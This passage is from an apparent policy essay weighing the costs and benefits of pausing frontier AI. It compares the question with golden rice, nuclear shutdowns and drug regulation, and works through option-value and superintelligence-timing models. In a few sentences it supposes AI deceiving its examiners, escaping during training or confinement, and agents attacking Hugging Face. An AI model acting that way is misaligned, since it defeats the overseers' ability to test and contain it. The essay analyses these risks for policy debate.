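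The main dispute is about the 2002 starting date. In *Disembedding grain* (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover blamed plant breeding for much of the delay. By their account, the seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001, in a kind of rice commonly grown in the United States. Breeders had to cross the new trait into varieties suited to Asian fields, and they harvested the first field-grown crop only in 2004. In 2016 the best lines still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the trait. Stone and Glover concluded that the new strains "simply are not ready".

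Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had taken the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders. They also argued that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Regulators assess each insertion of the new genes into a plant's DNA separately, which makes it expensive to develop many insertions side by side. Breeders therefore had to settle on one and cross it into local varieties step by step. This is a fair point, and it makes technical and regulatory delay hard to separate. But according to Stone and Glover, the institute was field-testing nine insertions in 2008, so the rules had not limited it to one.

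Indian farmers probably could not have planted a good variety of golden rice in 2002 under any rules. If breeding alone would have taken until 2008, only four of the ten years of delay were avoidable, and the undiscounted loss falls from 2 million life-years to about 800,000, which is still very large.

Vitamin A deficiency also had remedies other than golden rice. In the Philippines, the share of children with the deficiency fell from 40.1 per cent in 2003 to 15.2 per cent in 2008, after the government introduced supplements, nutrition education and fortified foods. Wesseler and Zilberman chose India partly because they expected the deficiency to last longer there, so this objection weakens their figure less than it would weaken one for the Philippines.

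Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports a newer, much broader estimate by Abi Olvera that delay in 11 countries killed about 106,000 children and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000. The article cites in support a World Health Organization estimate that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year and that half of them die within twelve months. The WHO estimate dates from the 1990s, and deaths from the deficiency have fallen a great deal since, to around 17,000 worldwide in 2021 on one estimate, so Olvera's total could be several times too high.

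The clearest precautionary delay to Golden Rice came in April 2024, when the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the commercial growing permit that regulators had approved in July 2021. The court cited scientists' disagreement about the risks and forbade planting until the government agencies "submit proof of safety", according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already given the rice favourable food-safety evaluations. The delays before 2021 had mixed causes. In *Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise*, the Filipino plant breeder Emil Javier named the time needed to perfect the technology, the regulators' protracted steps and the opponents' use of the courts.

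### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's other reactors also went out of service over the following months. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that higher energy prices led households to use less energy, which left some of them colder in winter, and that deaths in very cold weather rose. They attributed the extra deaths to the halt in nuclear power.

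Neidell and colleagues compared the deaths from higher prices with the accident's toll. No death could yet be attributed directly to radiation, though projections put the eventual number at 130. The evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people. In a research brief on the same work, they wrote that deaths from higher prices would probably overtake the accident's toll within four years if the pattern in the places they had studied held for the whole country.

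This comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing other reactors could not undo the accident but might have prevented another, so the harm from the shutdown should be weighed against the chance of another meltdown multiplied by the harm it would do. Most of the accident's toll also came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Those 1,232 deaths could therefore be counted as further harm from excessive caution, unless staying put would have killed more people.

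Precaution was clearly the main reason the reactors stayed off at first. But Japan also had to build a new nuclear regulator, and operators needed the agreement of local governments that no longer trusted them. Some of the delay would have happened even if the national government had given no weight to precaution.

The German evidence includes better data on what replaced the reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

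In an earlier draft from 2019, Jarvis and colleagues estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported their figure of 1,100 extra deaths annually. Any such total depends on how many deaths the researchers attribute to a given amount of soot and the price they put on each death.

Even the lower range is a problem for defenders of the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the benefits could exceed the costs only if policymakers significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. Nobody has reliable odds for a meltdown in a densely populated country, as defenders can point out. But coal smoke kills people every year, and accidents would have to be very bad or not so rare to outweigh those deaths.

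Politics explains part of the German decision. A coalition that included the Greens had legislated for a nuclear phase-out in 2002. Angela Merkel's government postponed it in 2010, then reversed itself months later, after Fukushima. The 2011 reversal changed fairly little compared with the 2002 law. The study compares the phase-out with keeping the reactors running, so it counts the whole cost, but that cost comes from decades of opposition to nuclear power and not only from one precautionary decision.

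### When officials ignored the warnings

The best-known collection of cases on the other side is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001. It tells the history of 14 hazards, including asbestos, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and mad cow disease. In most of them, someone raised a credible alarm years or decades before the authorities acted.

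In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not ban the last forms of asbestos until 1999. By 1965 scientists had evidence, but not proof, that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. According to a Dutch estimate, if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided some 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion.

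Like the golden rice calculation, this one involves moving a decision to an earlier date and counting the difference, so the answer depends on whether the earlier date was realistic. But attributing deaths is easier here, because mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, whereas a child with measles may die for many reasons.

The agency chose hazards that were understood well enough by 2001 to judge how governments had handled them, and all 14 turned out to be real. The cases show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but they cannot show how often warnings are right, because they leave out warnings that proved wrong.

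A second volume addressed this objection in 2013. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, whom Sachs had cited for their doubts about risk trade-offs, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize blight. Most of the others involved a real risk, an unsettled scientific question, or an alarm that no regulator had acted on.

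This result is a serious embarrassment for the critics, who chose the examples themselves. But the 88 cases are ones that somebody thought worth complaining about, not a random sample of precautions, so "four in 88" is not a measure of how often regulators raise false alarms. The test also covers only whether the hazard was real. Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count as a false alarm, because reactors can melt down, even if smoke from the coal burned instead killed far more people than the reactors would have. Hansen and Tickner showed that most of the feared hazards had not been refuted. That does not settle whether the responses did more good than harm, which is what Sunstein and the economists care about.

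### Nuclear and drug regulators as models for AI

The blogger Scott Alexander drew on American nuclear and drug regulation in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten post about a debate on pausing AI. One participant, David Manheim, had proposed a body like the FDA to examine frontier models. Alexander argued that regulation "fails in a predictable direction" because it usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. He thought an AI regulator would probably be overcautious and drastically slow or stop progress, but that the AI it allowed would be safe. In his view, this should depress someone who fears only more spam, but might be acceptable to someone who fears that AI will destroy the world.

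Critics of a pause cite the same history, so its accuracy matters. Alexander gave no sources for it, and the nuclear half needs correcting. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, though it released little radiation. He also wrote that the commission had prevented any plant from being built until 2023, but dozens of reactors that utilities had ordered earlier came into service in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

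New reactor orders collapsed partly because stricter rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive.

Alexander wrote that hundreds of thousands of people die from unnecessary delays to drugs. The estimate by Philipson and colleagues covers only one reform and is at most 310,000 life-years. That is a much smaller toll than 310,000 lives, since one death at age forty can mean forty lost life-years. The true total over several decades could still be in the range Alexander gave, but nobody has measured it well enough to say.

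He also overstates how reliably regulators keep out bad products. One of the agency's 14 late lessons is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that the FDA approved and doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. A trial in 1953 found that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

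That failure is relevant to AI because it took a generation to appear. The FDA does well only when a trial of a few years reveals the harm. Alexander himself raised a similar worry that a sufficiently capable AI might deceive its examiners, or be dangerous even inside the test environment. If so, an AI regulator could cause delays like the FDA's without providing the same safety benefits.

### What a comparable AI case would need

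Anyone who wants to carry these estimates over to a pause on frontier AI would need three things that the historical cases supply at least roughly:

- **A known benefit.** Scientists knew what vitamin A does for a deficient child, and engineers knew how much electricity a reactor produces. A model that nobody has trained has no such record, and claims about the cures it would bring are forecasts.
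- **A countable number of people waiting.** Health surveys can estimate how many Indian children lack vitamin A. One can count the people who die of cancer each year, but not the share whom the next frontier model, as opposed to existing models or ordinary research, would have saved.
- **A bounded worst case.** A bad drug harms the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it. Even a reactor accident has limits that an economist can put a price on and subtract. If the worst outcome of going ahead is the loss of human control over AI, there may be no later date at which anybody could correct the mistake.

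A narrow restriction could come close to meeting all three. If a government halted a medical AI system midway through a successful trial, researchers could count the patients and estimate the lives lost much as they do for a drug. A halt to frontier training is less like the precedents because it would delay only systems that have not been built.

The historical studies also relied on comparisons with countries that had gone ahead. Grabowski could compare American drugs with British ones, and Kelsey was proved right because other countries had sold thalidomide. If one country paused AI alone, its citizens could see what happened elsewhere. A worldwide pause would leave no country for comparison, so both the lives lost by waiting and the disasters avoided could only be estimated with models.

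## When waiting is worth its cost

Economists have modeled this kind of choice since 1974, when two papers analyzed whether to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

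Suppose a planner can clear a forest for farmland now or next year. She knows what the crops will earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain medicinal plants that nobody has studied. The usual method is to average the forest's possible values and clear it if the crops are worth more. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They overlook the option of studying the forest for a year before deciding.

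The option value of waiting is the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until people know more. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a planner deciding whether to clear a forest. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if its genetic information proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If she waits to find out, she can keep the forest and get 320 if the information is valuable, or clear it and get 140 instead of 60 if it is not. According to the chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

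Arrow and Fisher did not think that irreversible actions were always wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended their result against a critic and pointed out that immediate development can still be the right choice. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will underestimate the case for preservation, but even with learning counted, that case may be too weak to justify waiting.

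### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is worth +100 if safe and −300 if unsafe, with a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Once a company deploys it, nobody can withdraw it. Deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average.

The company could instead wait a year, which costs 10 and reveals the truth with probability *q*. If the technology turns out to be safe, the company deploys it and gets 100. If it turns out to be unsafe, the company drops it and gets nothing. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 80 on average. If the year teaches nothing, the company is back where it started, with a technology worth 20. So waiting is worth:

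−10 + 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 10 + 60*q*

Waiting beats deploying now only if *q* exceeds 1/6. If *q* is 1/2, waiting is worth 40, twice as much as deploying now. If *q* is zero, waiting is worth only 10, and each further year of waiting loses another 10. After three such years, the company would have done better to abandon the technology at the start.

The 60 in the formula is the expected loss that knowledge would let the company avoid, a 20% chance of losing 300. The +100 drops out because a safe technology will still be available next year. Large benefits count against waiting only if waiting loses some of them, and the 10 already includes that loss. If waiting cost 30, *q* would have to exceed 1/2 for waiting to be worthwhile.

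The case for waiting also depends heavily on irreversibility. If the company could withdraw an unsafe product after losing only 30, deploying now would be worth 74. Waiting a year would be worth only 70, even if the company were certain to learn whether the product was safe, so it should deploy now.

A pause can also be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer. Each percentage point cut from the chance of disaster is worth 4, because it replaces a 1% chance of losing 300 with a 1% chance of gaining 100. If a year of engineering cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to below 17.5%, the pause is worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the technology is safe.

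For someone who would otherwise go ahead, a pause is worthwhile only if it produces information or safety. Anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 25% would not deploy the technology, since they would expect it to do more harm than good on average. Many supporters of an AI pause probably believe something like this about the next few generations of models. They have a reason to stop even if they would learn nothing from a pause, but that reason supports a ban that lasts until the odds improve, which would require new information or better safety.

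### When better science justifies caution now

The example involves a single yes-or-no decision, but many hazards build up with use, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. For these hazards, the prospect of better science can be an argument against caution. If scientists will soon know how harmful a substance is, people could keep using it and cut back later if they have to. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, called this strategy "learn then act" and the precautionary alternative "act then learn".

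They compared two imaginary societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it. People in both consume a substance over two periods, and the damage depends on how much of it has accumulated. The society that expects to learn more has a reason to consume more at first, because better knowledge will make it better off later. But its future is also less predictable, since the amount people can safely consume will depend on what scientists find, and this gives prudent people a reason to consume less now.

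Gollier and colleagues proved that, in several important cases, the second effect is stronger only if people's prudence, *P*, is more than twice their risk aversion, *A*. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. If *v* is the value people get from consumption, then *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″.

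With a common choice of *v*, this amounts to saying that people would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many people would refuse that bet. The paper calls its conditions "quite restrictive but plausible", and the estimates of risk aversion it reports range from far below the required level to far above it.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition holds. In one simulation, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4 when people could undo the accumulation, and to less than 2 when they could not. When people were more risk-averse, the condition failed, the two effects opposed each other, and better information sometimes raised consumption.

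Gollier and colleagues, who were interpreting the Rio Declaration, derive a weak precautionary principle. Under it, people should use less of a substance while scientists study it, rather than stop using it until somebody proves it safe.

Opponents of a pause can use "learn then act" too. A government could decline to halt AI training now, arguing that a halt is expensive and that it will know more about the danger in a year. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty with climate change, where acting early may mean spending money a country cannot get back and waiting may lead to irreversible warming.

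### Losses that waiting makes permanent

A planner who leaves a forest alone for a year does little harm, but an AI pause does more if the next models would have saved lives. Sunstein (2010) observed in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves only forwards. For example, someone who dies in the second year of a pause cannot benefit from a cure that arrives in the fourth.

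These deaths come from the background hazard, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe that continues while one waits. In the example they count toward the cost of waiting, so 10 may be much too low. If waiting cost more than 60, no amount of learning could justify it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence is based largely on this cost.

Supporters of a pause can answer that some losses are different in kind. Sunstein distinguished the value of keeping options open from the idea that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are unique. Human extinction would be such a loss because nobody would be left to recover from it. That is a good reason to replace the −300 with a much larger loss, but it does not reduce the number of deaths during a pause.

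### Adopting a technology slowly

People can also adopt a technology gradually and watch what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

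Society learns by waiting, because every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen arrives after 20 years on average. By its formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster.

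Acemoglu and Lensman reach the odd result that faster growth in a technology can favour slower adoption, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Second, a fast-growing technology has most of its value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it, though this will not persuade people who care mainly about those alive today. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

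The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster takes 20 years to appear. If it took two years on average, their formula would give full adoption in about 12 or 13 years. They present the calculation as a simple example and warn that the right values are hugely uncertain.

The model supports slow deployment better than it supports a halt to training. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, whereas a halt to frontier training would stop the improvement. The paper proposes taxing use of the technology and banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. It argues that firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

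### Learning that requires use

In that model, people learn just as much about the danger if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". His own model (final version 2025) instead assumes learning by doing, in which people are more likely to discover that AI is harmful if they adopt it more widely.

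This can reverse the advice. Suppose the earlier technology brings its gain of 100 or loss of 300 every year, a year of full use reveals whether it is safe, and people can then withdraw it. If the chance that it is unsafe is 30%, using it for the first year loses 20 on average. In the second year people keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Ignoring discounting, they gain 50 on average over the two years, although someone looking only at the first year would have refused to start.

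If people cannot withdraw the technology, they lose another 20 on average in the second year, and full use is no longer justified. Gans accepts that irreversibility brings back a reason for caution. But he finds that some early adoption can still be worthwhile because people learn from it, even for a planner who expects the technology to do slightly more harm than good.

Environmental economists had a similar argument decades earlier. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier used the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the extra reason for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces information. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this kind of learning strengthens the case for some development, but they doubted that it was common. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, whereas biologists can study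 a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. They thought the harms of development could usually be studied without developing first, as the plants can.

During a halt to frontier AI training, people could keep learning about existing models but not about how a more capable one behaves, and experiments on weaker models may not reveal that. One answer is for a company to train a model slightly more capable than the last one and study it in confinement, much as an oil company drills a test well. That favours pacing development over halting it completely. But if the model might escape during training, running the test creates the risk it is meant to measure.

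### Would an early pause have taught enough?

It is hard to estimate how much people would learn during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain in a model of pacing AI. Because of the same uncertainty, people dispute whether the pause that the 2023 open letter called for would have been worthwhile.

Like Amodei, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the transition to advanced AI, sees little use in a pause shortly after GPT-4's release. He adds that AI will be able to do much of the research. He thinks a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI can substantially help with the problems the pause is meant to solve. He would rather have an international pause in two years than one now, though he calls his views tentative and supports efforts to make a pause possible.

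In the worked example, an early pause might have a *q* of 5% and a later one a *q* of 50%. The early pause would then be worth 13, which is less than the 20 from going ahead, and the later pause would be worth 40. If governments will tolerate only one pause, they should save it for later.

Supporters of an early pause question whether only one pause is possible. A first pause would set a precedent and force governments to build the systems needed for a second. Inspectors can learn to check what a data centre is doing even if its models can't yet help with research. In the example, the early pause loses 7 compared with going ahead, and the later one gains 20, so the early loss is roughly offset if the early pause makes the later one 35 percentage points more likely. That would be a large effect for a precedent, but not an absurd one if the later pause would otherwise be impossible to organise.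 Davidson worries that a first pause with no visible benefit would make people less willing to try again.

They also doubt that better AI will help where help is most needed. Training works best with plenty of data and quick feedback, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can quickly check an answer in philosophy or long-term strategy. By the time of a later pause, AI might have sped up the building of powerful technology far more than the thinking about what to do with it. It might even slow that thinking by making bad ideas more persuasive. Davidson, however, expects AI to speed up philosophy more than the experimental sciences, because philosophers do not have to wait for experiments.

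A later pause also depends on somebody choosing the right moment. The most useful time to stop would be just before AI becomes dangerous, when AI can help most, but nobody knows when that is. Stopping even a month too late could be a catastrophe, which would be worse than losing a year by stopping too early.

Davidson seems to be right that researchers would have learned little from GPT-4. The argument about precedent still holds, because it does not depend on how capable the models were. His objection is weaker against a pause in 2026, since researchers can now study agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. They would still need access to the most capable models and the computing power to run experiments on them. A government that ordered a pause might have to provide both, because companies that cannot train a successor may have less reason to pay for the research.

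## What delaying advanced AI would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes those deaths as the baseline for judging any delay. If superintelligent AI could cure diseases and reverse ageing, some people would die during a pause who could otherwise have lived for a very long time. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which might kill a patient who will die of the disease without it. He thinks the common comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who refuses to play is safe.

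In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by how they affect people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may exist later, which makes human extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Bostrom left future generations for later work, but wrote in a note above the paper's online version that he might never do that work. He also wrote that his models do not on their own support any particular policy.

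### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average before an accident or something similar killed them.

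Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold is much lower if the medical benefits are modest. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, launching it would be worthwhile only if the risk were below one third. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

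The 97% figure is based on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40, which most people probably wouldn't do. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. He therefore adds a version, using estimates from health economics, in which each extra year matters less the more years a person already has. On its own, that change lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

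Impatience makes a bigger difference. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, then under Bostrom's formulas the longer life is worth about 33 years of life today and the shorter one about 18, which lowers the threshold to 44%. Someone who cares much more about the next few decades than about the year 3000 therefore has far less reason to take the risk.

### How long to wait

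A launch could also come later, after researchers have made the technology safer. The calculation below, a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, leaves out impatience and the quality of life. It finds the launch time that gives a person the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe at launch, *p*, starts at 50% and falls at a steady proportional rate *g* as safety research progresses. Let *m* be the background hazard, here the yearly risk that a person dies of something else while waiting. After *t* years the person's chance of surviving both is:

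e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* = 0.5 × e^(−*gt*)

Waiting shrinks the first factor at the rate *m*. It increases the second at the rate *gp*/(1 − *p*), which is large at first and falls as the risk does. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, and a little algebra gives the risk at that moment:

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *g*)

If the risk is already below this level, the person should launch at once.

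An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly hazard of 1/40, or 2.5%. If safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 10% a year, the person should launch when the risk reaches 20%, after about nine years. At 50% a year, they should launch when it reaches just under 5%, after about five years. At 2% a year, the formula gives 56%, which is above the starting risk, so they should launch immediately. The risk would fall too slowly to make up for the people who die during the wait.

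Bostrom's fuller model gives similar results. Starting from a 50% risk, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports a best wait of 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year. The second figure differs from the simplified one mainly because Bostrom measures progress as a yearly percentage cut rather than a continuous rate. By his formula, launching immediately at a 50% risk gives people an average of 700 more years, while waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910.

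The risk remaining at the best launch date can be very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 5% a year, the best launch date under Bostrom's formula is about nine years away, when the chance that the launch kills everyone is still 32%. Discounting the future also affects the best date, especially when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the model implies launching immediately without discounting, but waiting 29 years with a 3% discount rate.

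Bostrom's hazard of 2.5% probably overstates the harm of short waits. It is the yearly risk of death if people have 40 years left on average and the risk never changes, but most people die towards the end of their expected span. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With a hazard of 0.75% and *g* at 10%, the simplified model gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. The right figure for people alive today lies between the two, because their death rate will rise as they age.

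The best launch date also differs from person to person. With *g* at 10%, someone who expects to live 10 more years would want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live 60 more would wait 12 to 13 years. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom thinks old people value their remaining time more than is implied by the argument that a 70-year-old has already had a full life, so the young should come first. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that they want to go on living, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk everyone's life, including their grandchildren's, for the chance of living longer.

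### A short pause once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom also divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. The second begins when developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can then study that system and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly early in this phase, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

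In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for three to four months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and finally 2%. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, developers should pause for 1.3 years after building the system. At 20%, they should pause for about nine months, and at 1% they should not pause at all. Even at 99%, the best pause is less than six years.

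These answers depend heavily on the schedule Bostrom assumed. The two periods of fast progress last 1.3 years in total, and that figure recurs throughout his results because, in his model, delay is no longer justified once progress slows. Nobody knows how long such fast progress would last. If it lasted three years, the best pause would probably be about that long.

Bostrom also argues that developers should, in many cases, shorten the first phase if they can. If the system is ten years away, the starting risk is 50% and the rates of progress are the same, they would do best to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

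If he is right, governments should not stop frontier training now but should be ready to stop deployment later. However, the model assumes that the danger begins at launch. A company with a finished superintelligence would have to keep it from escaping or being stolen for as long as the pause lasted. Rushing to build it also gives up whatever researchers could have learned from weaker systems about how to do that.

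### Whose losses count

On an impersonal view, deaths during a pause are a real loss, but unlike a catastrophe that destroys civilisation, they do not prevent humanity from having a good future. The hazard *m* in the simplified model should therefore be the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that chance is 0.1% (an illustrative figure) and *g* is still 10%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

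The table shows how the two views diverge, with the risk starting at 50% and falling at 10% a year.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person alive today survives the wait and the launch | Chance that civilisation survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 19 | 7% | 58% | 91% |
| 39 | 1% | 37% | 95% |

In the table, a wait of nine years is best for the average living person, and a wait of 39 years is best for civilisation. Waiting 39 years would leave that person with a much lower chance than an immediate launch would. Compared with a nine-year wait, a 19-year wait lowers the person's chance by about a tenth but removes more than half of the danger to civilisation. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and only somewhat about future generations, could reasonably choose to wait 19 years instead of nine.

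Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known statement of the impersonal view. It estimates how many people could live if humanity eventually settled the galaxies around ours. Even on its most conservative estimate, each second of delay loses a hundred trillion potential human lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that whether humanity settles these galaxies matters more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the timing by only years or decades.

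If the future lasts a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause on AI would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million.

Opponents of a pause can fairly object that this argument would justify too much. Nobody can predict the effects of a pause to within one part in a hundred million, and a pause might even raise the risk. Many people will also find it hard to accept an argument that gives almost no weight to the 62 million deaths in each year of waiting. But the impersonal case for a pause doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. If a pause cut the risk by several percentage points, as supporters believe, people who give future generations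 only a little weight could still favour it.

An impersonal view does not justify waiting forever, because other disasters could destroy civilisation in the meantime. An older model by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, focuses on these other risks and calculates how much extra danger from AI would cancel out the benefit of AI arriving sooner. It assumes that safe advanced AI would make the other extinction risks negligible.

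GiveWell used answers from participants at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI, which leaves 14 from other causes. Spread evenly over the model's 85 years, those 14 points come to about 0.17 a year, so getting safe AI ten years earlier would avoid about 1.7 points of risk. But if the rush raised the risk from AI from 5% to 7%, extinction would be more likely overall.

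With a hazard of 0.17% a year, the simplified model gives a wait of about 34 years, close to the 39 above. The participants were guessing, but an impersonal view would favour a short wait only if their guess were far too low. Even at 1% a year, which means a better than even chance of losing civilisation within 70 years, the model gives a wait of about 17 years.

### Wealth and length of life

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but began with economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone in any year of use. In one illustration, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year.

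Each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner accepts that risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts with this value at about six times. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday adds less to their lives, and a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. Eventually its value reaches ten times annual consumption, and the planner switches AI off.

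How soon the planner stops the technology depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. Under one common assumption in economics, the planner runs the technology for 40 years, by which time incomes have risen about 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one third. Under another common assumption, in which the benefit declines somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, when incomes are up by 57% and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

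Bostrom, summarising Jones's results, notes that the planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. Someone already rich may not want to gamble their life on becoming richer, but might gamble it on living longer, especially if they would otherwise die soon. The argument against a long pause is therefore much stronger when it is based on cures than on economic growth.

### Objections to Bostrom's argument

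Bostrom's paper shocked Häggström, who wanted the driver in the fog to stop the car. In *Full speed ahead!* he complains that the paper mostly supports rushing towards superintelligence while letting Bostrom deny that he recommended it. He calls the passage in which Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations.

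Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethical view, so its implications are worth working out. This is common practice in philosophy. However, the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that the analogy applies only to existing people, and a hurried policymaker could easily miss that restriction.

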